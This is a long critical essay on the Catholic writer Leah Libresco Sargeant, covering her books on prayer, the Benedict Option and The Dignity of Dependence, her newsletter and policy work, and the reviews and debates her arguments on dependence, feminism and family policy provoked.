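Reviewers wrote warmly about *Arriving at Amen*. Patrick Mary Briscoe (2015), a Dominican friar, thought its great strength was showing how people's philosophical prejudices turn up in their prayers. His example was Libresco's resistance to petition, which he called Kantian and Stoic. Someone who thinks she should do her duty and bear what comes will find it hard to ask for favors. The Jesuit David Paternostro, whose review she quoted in *Here's what a Jesuit Priest has to say about my book!* (2015), liked her principle of doing everything *fortissimo*, mistakes included, because loud mistakes get noticed and corrected. A Protestant blogger, in Patheos' *Leah Libresco's Arriving at Amen* (2015), admired her for writing as a learner instead of an expert.

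These were friendly readers, and the Protestant was reviewing a free copy for a book club on the site that hosted Sargeant's blog. Ten years later, East was a little more critical of the conversion story. He thought Sargeant, who had taken up baking to get over Gnosticism, told it in almost purely mental terms, like a brain in a vat.

### Dreher's proposal

Sargeant's second book, *Building the Benedict Option* (2018), is about praying with other people. Ignatius Press published it with a foreword by Rod Dreher, a conservative writer whose book *The Benedict Option* had come out the year before.

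Dreher argued that Christian conservatives had permanently lost the culture wars. According to Mark Gordon's *Getting Practical with the Benedict Option* (2018), Dreher wanted Christians to make a "strategic withdrawal" from modern Western culture, strengthen their ties with one another, and shield their children from a society at odds with their faith. His model was Benedict of Nursia, the sixth-century monk who left a corrupt Rome for the mountains and whose followers preserved Christian culture after the empire fell. The name "Benedict Option" comes from the last paragraph of *After Virtue*, where MacIntyre, the philosopher whose path to Catholicism resembled Sargeant's, wrote that the modern world was waiting for another, "doubtless very different," St. Benedict.

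Many Christians thought Dreher was telling them to run away from the world. A reader's letter in Christianity Today's *The Idea of a Christian Village* gave the Wesleyans as a better example, because they formed small religious groups but also evangelized, helped elect William Wilberforce to Parliament and worked to end slavery. Dreher repeatedly denied that he wanted a complete withdrawal. In The American Conservative, he quoted a passage from his book about the monastery at Norcia, Benedict's birthplace. The prior told him that the monks' rejection of the world came with "a yes too," and that they had so many guests and pilgrims it was exhausting.

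Gordon accepted that Dreher was not telling anyone to cut themselves off from society, but he found it much harder to say what Dreher did want people to do. Sargeant tried to fill this gap.

### Pasta, paper plates and Night Office

Sargeant starts from loneliness. She thinks many Americans have become "accidental Stylites," after St. Simeon Stylites, who lived on top of a column in Syria for thirty-seven years, in sight of his neighbors but apart from them. According to Public Discourse (2018), she blames smaller families, frequent moves, jobs that take over the rest of life, and a habit of keeping faith private, among other things. She also calls the problem "self-abboting," a term she took from Eve Tushnet, the winner of the Christian round in 2012. It means being one's own spiritual director because nobody else is around.

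She took the Dominicans she knew in Washington as her model more than Benedict. One of them became her godfather. When her office closed early on summer Fridays, she took the subway to their house of studies for Evening Prayer. She wanted to copy how they made room for prayer in the middle of a city. She also thought of the beguinages, late medieval communities where laywomen shared a life of prayer without permanent vows, though she admitted that her groups fell short of that.

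The advice is meant for the next two weeks to two months, she told the National Catholic Register in January 2019 (*Leah Libresco Builds the 'Benedict Option'*), so readers don't need to own a house or know where they will be living in a year. Much of it comes from her Friday dinners. Her job did not pay especially well but gave her Fridays off, which she spent cooking for whichever friends replied. They said Evening Office, ate, said Night Office, the last prayers of the day, and then had dessert.

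She recommends using the scheduling app Doodle to invite people, and starting reading groups that discuss essays, because more people will take part than in a book club. She also thinks events should be fairly specific. In The Jesuit Post's *Welcoming Communities with Leah Libresco* (2018), she recalls a parish's wine-and-cheese evenings for young adults, where the guests had only their age in common and ended up asking each other about work. She would rather hand out library copies of *A Man for All Seasons* and have everyone read a part, or ask each guest to bring a favorite hymn, a memorized poem or a story about a saint.

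Sargeant likes recipes that "fail gracefully," meaning they are hard to ruin. For a crowd, she makes one large pasta in a 16-quart pot and serves it on paper plates. She stopped making salad because nobody appreciated it. She and her husband have had 30 people to dinner in a studio apartment in New York, with some guests on folding chairs from the closet and the rest on the floor.

Prayer can go before or after almost anything. Some of their parties are secular, such as a reading of *Twelfth Night* on Twelfth Night, but guests who want to pray can come half an hour early. When several friends were looking for work, she had them over to write applications together, and they began with Evening Office and ended with Night Office. Rejections had once made her feel worthless. She considers that feeling a lie about human worth, and she wanted her friends to hear the truth before employers replied.

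### The charge of retreat

Friendly reviewers thought this fully answered the objection to Dreher. The Federalist's *Learning How To Make The 'Benedict Option' A Reality* (2018) credits Sargeant with settling the matter in three pages by writing about friars in a city instead of monks on a mountain. Gracy Olmstead, reviewing *Building the Benedict Option*, points to picnics in public parks and Shakespeare readings for believers and nonbelievers, and concludes that Sargeant has refuted the idea that the Benedict Option has to be insular.

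Sargeant has shown only that her own version of the Benedict Option is not a withdrawal from the world. She told The Jesuit Post that St. Benedict had been "dragged into this" without having much to do with it, and that she used the name because other people did. She likes New York Times columnist Ross Douthat's comparison of the Benedict Option to a ratchet, in which people start wherever they are and take one step toward a more serious religious life. That is hard to object to, but it is much milder than what Dreher had in mind. Examples like a pasta dinner do not address objections to Christians withdrawing from politics or keeping their children away from secular culture.

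Sargeant was more candid about the problem in *Fear and the Benedict Option*, an essay for First Things in May 2019. Asked whether Christians should open their doors or hunker down, she answers that they should do both, at different times. She borrows an image from a friend, who noticed that the apostles in Matthew's Gospel mend their nets as well as cast them. Most of her events were open to anyone she knew, but she also started a monthly dinner for Christians only.

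That dinner hurt one of her friends, who had been baptized but did not believe. The friend knew many of the guests and was willing to put up with the prayers. Sargeant tried to explain that the prayers were the point. She wanted a few evenings when anyone could start praying without worrying about giving offense or having to translate what they meant into secular terms. The wish was reasonable, particularly for someone who had spent years explaining Christians and atheists to each other. But it was still a withdrawal, if only for one evening a month, and she acknowledges the drawbacks.

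She was more worried about who else might come. The essay followed an attack on a San Diego synagogue by a member of an Orthodox Presbyterian church. She did not think it was enough that the man's pastor had never preached hatred. She repeated the writer Matthew Loftus's question of what someone steeped in racial hatred would have heard in church over the past five years that challenged it. She thought any group that withdraws from the world will attract some people who despise it, and that their anger can spread. She suggested praying regularly for people one fears and reading writers outside one's usual concerns, as she had done in a James Baldwin book club with two friends.

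These are sensible precautions against contempt, but they don't help a group judge when it has been mending nets for too long, and Sargeant offers no rule for that. Her own open parties are some evidence that she kept casting them. Susannah Black Roberts, an editor at Plough, told East about an afternoon when Sargeant made skillet cookies for half a dozen women with widely different views on abortion and had them talk about it. They did not end up agreeing, but Roberts said they reached "accurate disagreement," which is close to the purpose of the ideological Turing test.

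### Who can use the advice

The harshest review was Gordon's, in Plough, and it came from the opposite direction. He enjoyed the book and wished he had a friend like its author, but if a new dark age was really coming, he did not see how themed dinner parties could be an adequate response. The poor, the sick, the old and the imprisoned were missing from it, he complained, although caring for them is part of Benedict's Rule. So was manual labor. He also thought it strange to say so little about communities that already existed, such as the Catholic Worker and the Bruderhof. (Plough is the Bruderhof's own magazine.)

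Some of this criticism faults Sargeant for not writing a different book. She set out to help people do something within two months, and few readers could join the Bruderhof in that time. Olmstead also mentions casseroles and cookies for the physically hungry, so the book does not entirely leave out needy people. But Gordon is right that most of the people Sargeant feeds are her friends, and a method that begins with inviting friends will help friendless people least.

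Jake Meador liked the book but raised the issue of class in Mere Orthodoxy's *Book Review*. He expected the book to feel fresh to professionals in big northeastern cities and perhaps quite foreign to everyone else. He did not much blame Sargeant, who tells readers to plan around the needs of their own communities, since practical advice has to come from somebody's experience.

She is convincing on space and money, since hardly anyone has less room than a couple in a studio apartment, and a pot of pasta is about as cheap as a dinner for 30 can be. She also has ideas for people who cannot host at home. Time is a harder problem. The Friday dinners depended on a free day every week and on friends who were also free that evening, and a nurse on night shifts or someone looking after a sick parent has neither.

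Her best suggestion for such people is to share chores they would have to do anyway. Besides the job applications, she describes a church that opened a laundromat, Wash This Way, where another church might have opened a coffee shop. It gave neighbors a clean, affordable place to do laundry and some company while they did it. This example comes closest to answering Gordon's complaint, though a laundromat takes a whole congregation and a fair amount of money.

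## Other Feminisms and The Dignity of Dependence

In 2020, Sargeant began writing mainly about the people with the least time for her dinners, such as those looking after a newborn or a sick parent. That December she published a short essay, Plough's *Dependence* (2020), arguing that political thinkers wrongly treat independence, rather than dependence, as the normal human condition.

Sargeant criticized liberalism in the philosophical sense, the tradition of John Locke, which takes the individual as the basic unit of society. She thought liberals could maintain this view only by making exceptions. In her account, they leave out the unborn child because she cannot live without her mother, treat childhood as "a rounding error," and overlook the weakness of old age because there was plenty of autonomy in the middle of life. Sargeant proposed that "dependence is our default state, and self-sufficiency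 the aberration." By dependence she meant the need for other people's care.

She called her alternative an "illiberalism of the weak." She wanted a politics centered on people who have no strength, and it confused her that both supporters and opponents of illiberal politics saw it as a creed of strength. Her reasons were largely religious. She quoted John Henry Newman, the Victorian cardinal, on the mistake of thinking that we belong to ourselves. She also quoted Teresa de Cartagena, a fifteenth-century Spanish nun who wrote about her own deafness and thought that suffering drags the sick by the cloak to God's banquet. Sargeant, who had once had a Pelagian wish to manage without help, argued that physical weakness breaks our pride and so prepares us to admit that we are morally weak too.

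The essay conflates autonomy as self-sufficiency, which nobody has, with autonomy as authority over one's own life, which most liberals defend. A man who cannot wash himself is dependent, but he can still insist on choosing who washes him. He may need that right more than a healthy man does, because people who rely on others are easy to bully. Sargeant's examples count against self-sufficiency as an ideal but do little to weaken the case for authority over one's own life.

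### The newsletter and the policy jobs

Sargeant started her newsletter, *Other Feminisms*, the same year. Ross Douthat had written a column imagining a conservative feminism that kept marriage, children and religion near the center of a good life. According to Mere Orthodoxy, Sargeant went further than most people who responded to the column by asking on Twitter for women to join a continuing discussion. She soon had more than 300. The Lamp, a Catholic magazine, describes the newsletter's purpose as advocating for women "in a world that makes an idol of autonomy."

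Readers' comments have remained an important part of Other Feminisms. Valerie Pavilonis, an editor at The Dispatch, told East that in college she had thought feminism was a "leviathan of lockstep progressive orthodoxy," and that the newsletter showed her other ways to be a feminist. She singled out Sargeant's attentiveness to her commenters. The newsletter is free and comes out twice a week, according to the newsletter directory Reletter, which lists 308 issues. After the book came out, East reported that the newsletter had more than five thousand subscribers.

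Sargeant earned her living elsewhere, first by running campus debates for Braver Angels, which brings political opponents together to argue in public, and then by working on family policy at the Niskanen Center. She described the Niskanen job to a colleague, Geoff Kabaservice, in *Rethinking feminism and dependence, with Leah Libresco Sargeant* (2026). There she mainly advocated for a larger Child Tax Credit and a "baby bonus," a cash payment right after a birth. Parents could use it to pay the hospital bill, or to convert a back room so that a grandmother could stay for a month or two.

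Her case for the money starts with the higher cost of children in rich countries. As wages rise, a parent who steps back from work gives up more pay, and child care costs more too. She wants government to cushion the loss but says it cannot cancel it. The Child Tax Credit was worth up to $2,200 a child for 2025, less than a twentieth of the pay a parent would lose by leaving a $50,000 job for a year. Even a generous bonus would leave most of the gap. The payment makes better sense as help with the first weeks than as a way to change anyone's mind about having children. Sargeant seems to half agree, since she told Kabaservice that people also need to hear what is good about marriage and children, and that survey scores for happiness will not persuade them.

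She also worried about what she called "paper promises," benefits that families are legally entitled to but cannot collect. Someone who gives up on one badly run program may not bother applying to a better one.

She has since left the Niskanen Center, which now lists her as editorial director of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. The institute works on scientific funding, skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology, so family policy is probably no longer the main focus of her day job.

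### The argument of the book

Sargeant wrote much of *The Dignity of Dependence* between jobs and around pregnancies. She finished the proposal on maternity leave with her second child and turned in the manuscript a few weeks after her third was born. University of Notre Dame Press published it in October 2025 in its Catholic Ideas for a Secular World series.

Sargeant begins from the claim she made in *Plough*, that full autonomy "is not a possibility for any adult." In a passage quoted in The Federalist's *Women Are Not Defective Men No Matter What Feminists Tell You* (2025), she writes that a culture that admires autonomy anyway can at best regard childhood as "a brief, slightly embarrassing apprenticeship" and "round up" to count children as human.

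She then argues that people have nonetheless designed the physical and working world for an autonomous person, whom they picture as a man. Her examples are the height of kitchen counters, standard doses of medicine, and career tracks that demand the most from women in their fertile years. Researchers often leave women out of drug trials, partly because hormonal cycles complicate the results, and doctors then prescribe the drugs to women who have those cycles.

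A woman who does not fit this world usually has to alter herself. Sargeant counts breast pumps, hormonal IUDs, abortion and, in the future, artificial wombs among these alterations. She thinks employers and others welcome the alterations because they can then deal with a woman and not be "inconvenienced by the fact of her being a woman."

Sargeant argues that if women are equal to men only so far as they can replace men, then every pregnancy counts against them. She rejects that condition, holding that women's equality "is not the same as asserting interchangeability with men" and that a just society would give women equal standing as they are.

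The last step is to arrange society around need. This includes policies such as longer national parental leave, pension credit for unpaid care, and Medicaid rules that pay relatives better for looking after disabled family members. She also suggests habits, such as friends taking turns treating each other until nobody remembers who owes what. She tells of a 79-year-old veteran who was snowed in and couldn't visit his wife in her nursing home. He was mortified to have to ask for help on Facebook, and neighbors came with shovels and a tractor.

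A reader can accept the first two steps and still want women to have more autonomy, in the sense of control over their own lives. Sargeant needs a further argument to show that contraception and abortion are concessions to a male standard, and most of her critics have challenged her on this point.

### Airbags and breast pumps

Cars are her best-known example. A short driver slides her seat forward to reach the pedals, which can put her so close to the steering wheel that the airbag is still inflating when it hits her. Sargeant told Kabaservice that women break ribs in minor crashes where men do not. Josh Herring's review in Religion & Liberty Online, *We Are All Dependent—And That's Our Strength*, quotes her account of women in the 1990s who petitioned for a switch to turn the airbag off. Manufacturers opposed the legislation.

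The danger was much worse in those years than it is now. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration attributes about 290 deaths from 1990 to 2008 to airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. Nearly 90% of these deaths happened in vehicles built before 1998. Manufacturers then made airbags less forceful. A federal rule phased in from 2003 also requires manufacturers to test the driver's airbag with a dummy the size of a small woman up against the steering wheel.

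The crash-test dummy that regulators use to represent women is the size of a fifth-percentile woman, about 4 feet 11 inches tall and 108 pounds, not a fifth-percentile man, as Sargeant says. Her complaint is still partly right, because engineers largely scaled the dummy down from a male one, and 95% of women are bigger than it is. She expects regulators to start using a more realistic female dummy between 2026 and 2028.

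Women still do worse than men in comparable crashes, though the gap has narrowed. The safety agency's researchers estimated in 2022 that women in front seats were about 18% more likely than men to die in a similar impact in vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009, and about 6% more likely in models from 2010 to 2020. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2021 that much of the difference in injuries came from women driving smaller, lighter cars and being in different kinds of crashes, although women's higher risk of leg injuries remained after accounting for these factors. Sargeant is right that engineers can change a design that hurts women, but her present-tense description of this one is out of date, because they have been changing it for more than twenty years.

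The breast pump is harder to criticize because it works. Sargeant objects to its use as a substitute for maternity leave. American law guarantees no paid leave after a birth, and eligibility for unpaid leave depends on the size of the employer and how long the mother has worked there. A mother who cannot afford unpaid leave effectively has none. The pump lets her return to work while her body is still recovering, and lets her employer think it has accommodated her. In the book, Sargeant writes that such devices "exist primarily" to fit mothers into working life in the way most convenient for employers.

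"Primarily" is too strong. Mothers on leave use pumps too, so that someone else can take the 3 a.m. feeding, and some want to go back to work. But her point about substitution is sound. A lactation room costs an employer much less than three months' pay, and an employer who has provided one can more easily say the problem is solved.

Agnes Howard, who teaches humanities at Valparaiso University, liked the book but thought Sargeant was too kind about how the world came to be designed without women in mind. Sargeant describes women as if they had arrived late and unexpectedly. In Christianity Today's *Needing Help Is Normal* (2025), Howard replies that some of the people who built that world knew women existed and kept them out on purpose. She adds that the men they designed it for weren't independent either, since they had wives, secretaries and others to do the cooking and organizing.

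Her second point improves Sargeant's argument, because it explains how so many men could believe they were self-sufficient. Her first is more awkward for Sargeant. A designer who forgot about women can fix the mistake once somebody points it out, but someone who gained by excluding them has a reason to resist. Women mostly overcame that resistance through the campaigns for legal rights that Sargeant's liberal opponents claim as their own tradition. Sargeant does credit mainstream feminism with "significant victories" and says she has benefited from them.

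### Sex-realist feminism and reproductive autonomy

In a 2023 essay for First Things, the legal scholar Erika Bachiochi called the kind of feminism Sargeant writes "sex-realist feminism," meaning feminism that seeks equality for women while treating the differences between the sexes as real and important. Bachiochi directs the Wollstonecraft Project, which gave Sargeant a $20,000 fellowship to write the book. East counts Abigail Favale and Angela Franks among sex-realist feminism's Christian writers, who are mostly pro-life, and counts writers such as Mary Harrington and Louise Perry as looser allies. Sargeant prefers to call herself a feminist, or a pro-life feminist if people need warning.

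Sargeant does not advocate the "tradwife" life, the online ideal of a wife who runs the home alone and greets her husband with a drink. She told Kabaservice that this treats a husband as a guest, and that she was too sick during pregnancy to do all the housework even if she had wanted to. She wants mothers to have better options for working or staying home, and does not tell them which to choose.

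Liberal feminists think that women cannot have those choices unless they can decide whether and when to bear a child. Only women get pregnant, and in a market economy, whoever leaves work or school to have a baby loses pay, experience and often the means to leave a bad marriage. Better parental leave would reduce those losses, but it would not remove the months of sickness, the risk of injury or the years of care that follow. So liberal feminists regard contraception and legal abortion as conditions of equality, and many would add that nobody should have to let another use her body against her will. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan goes further and calls monogamous marriage and norms of chastity parts of a "patriarchal infrastructure."

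Sargeant answers that this accepts the male standard and leaves women with the burden of meeting it. She writes that women should not face "an entry price in blood for an illusion of equality." She asks whether our idea of a person can include a mother and her baby while the baby is still inside her.

The two sides could agree on nearly every benefit in her book and still disagree about whether the fetus is a person. If it is, its dependence is no reason to disregard it. But dependence does not show that the fetus is a person, so Sargeant's account of need cannot settle the question for someone who doubts it.

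East admires the book but raises a related objection, that it is weakest where Sargeant presents major positions without the Catholic teaching that supports them. He thinks a reader who shares her questions about hormonal birth control still cannot reach her "staunch opposition" to it without the Church's authority.

He is more persuasive about contraception than about abortion. Some nonreligious people argue that a fetus has a right to life, but it is much harder to find a secular reason why a married woman with four children should not take the Pill to avoid a fifth. She is not taking it to suit her employer. Sargeant praises disability activists for demanding designs that adjust to the user, and many women would say the Pill is such a design.

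### The debate with Helen Andrews

In November 2025 Sargeant appeared on Douthat's New York Times podcast, *Interesting Times*, opposite Helen Andrews, a conservative essayist who thought feminism had gone much too far. A month earlier, Andrews had published "The Great Feminization" in Compact magazine. She argued that women's growing numbers were damaging law, universities and business, and that the rule of law would not survive if most lawyers and judges were women.

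Sargeant accepted a modest version of Andrews's argument. She agreed that when one sex dominates a profession, the other may find its customs uncomfortable, and she would like schools to think harder about why so few men teach young children. But she rejected the claim that women are temperamentally bad at work that requires finding out the truth. She pointed out that most veterinarians are now women, so if sentiment and gossip ruin their judgment, more pets should be dying. If that isn't happening, she argued, Andrews has to explain what protects veterinary medicine and why it couldn't also protect the law.

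It is a good question, but counting pet deaths would not quite answer it, because better treatments could hide a decline in judgment and a vet finds out sooner than a judge whether she was wrong. Sargeant also told Kabaservice about a study in which female judges gave harsher sentences than male judges in roughly equivalent cases. The finding counts against the expectation that women are more lenient toward criminals, though she added that it does not show whose sentences were better. On the evidence they discussed, Andrews had not supported her very large claim. The two women shook hands afterward and saw each other socially that weekend.

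Becca Rothfeld, The Washington Post's nonfiction critic, reviewed the book that month, taking the debate into account. She found Sargeant impressive and "subtler and more slippery" than Andrews. She argued that sexism stands on two pillars. One is the belief that "female biology is moral destiny," and the other is the belief that this destiny is inferior. She thought Andrews accepted both and Sargeant rejected only the second. *A Sign of Feminist Failure* (Crisis Magazine, 2025), which is hostile to the review, quotes passages in which Rothfeld called Sargeant's position a softened version of the old hierarchy and objected to the "indignity of specialization."

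Sargeant told Kabaservice that she appreciated the paragraph about the pillars and that it placed her roughly correctly. She said that we are our bodies and do not merely operate them, an idea familiar from her earlier arguments against Gnosticism. But she denied that difference must mean inferiority. She also said that she does not believe in male and female virtues. In her view, courage and charity are for everyone, and people practice them according to their responsibilities.

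This makes her position less like "moral destiny" than Rothfeld suggests. Sargeant does not think that a woman who becomes a judge or a nun has missed her purpose as a woman. Rothfeld's objection has more force against Sargeant's opposition to abortion, because Sargeant would not let a woman with an unwanted pregnancy decline a responsibility that comes from her biology.

Some conservatives disliked the book for the opposite reason, and others liked it for a reason Sargeant might not welcome. She told Kabaservice that she got a lot of pushback on the right just for using the word "feminist." *The Necessity of Inequality* (2025), a review in The American Conservative, read her as setting out to destroy "the illusions of autonomy and egalitarianism." She does attack autonomy, but she rejects only one test of equality, and she does so to defend women's equal dignity.

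### Who should do the caring

In *Who Wants Populist Family Policy?*, published in The New Atlantis, Rita Koganzon, a political theorist at the University of North Carolina, worried about the role of the state but did not dispute sexual difference. She pointed out that feminists had made a similar argument after 1982, when the psychologist Carol Gilligan defended an "ethic of care" against theories of morality built on rights and impartial rules. They used it to ask for a larger welfare state, and some of their successors now want to abolish the family and share out its work. Koganzon asked why, if need matters most, the state should stop at subsidizing mothers. Like East, she suspected that Sargeant's real answer was Catholicism, which Sargeant had not defended to readers who do not share it.

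Sargeant replied in *A State That Supports Families, or a State-Shaped Family?*, an exchange with Koganzon published in the summer of 2026. She happily conceded that her ideas were old. She appealed to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do, and gave examples of government getting out of the way. Mothers could spend child-care vouchers on their own time at home with a baby. Disabled adults on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, would not lose money because their parents made them dinner. (The Social Security Administration had in fact stopped counting free food against the benefit in September 2024, though free housing could still reduce it.)

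Koganzon wanted the airbags fixed, but she was not reassured. She wrote that vouchers look "rather pitiful" to a secular feminist compared with free public child care, and that without a firm boundary the family could drown "in a sea of need."

Herring, writing in Religion & Liberty Online, reported her proposals for government without objecting to them, although the site's publisher, the Acton Institute, champions free markets. He wrote at length about her "gift economy," in which people give without keeping accounts and expect help when their own turn comes.

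Only some of Sargeant's proposals carry the risk Koganzon describes. A baby bonus leaves parents to decide how to use the money, and officials need to know little more than that a baby has arrived. But if Medicaid pays a daughter to look after her disabled father, somebody has to decide how many hours he needs, check that she worked them, and judge whether she cared for him well enough.
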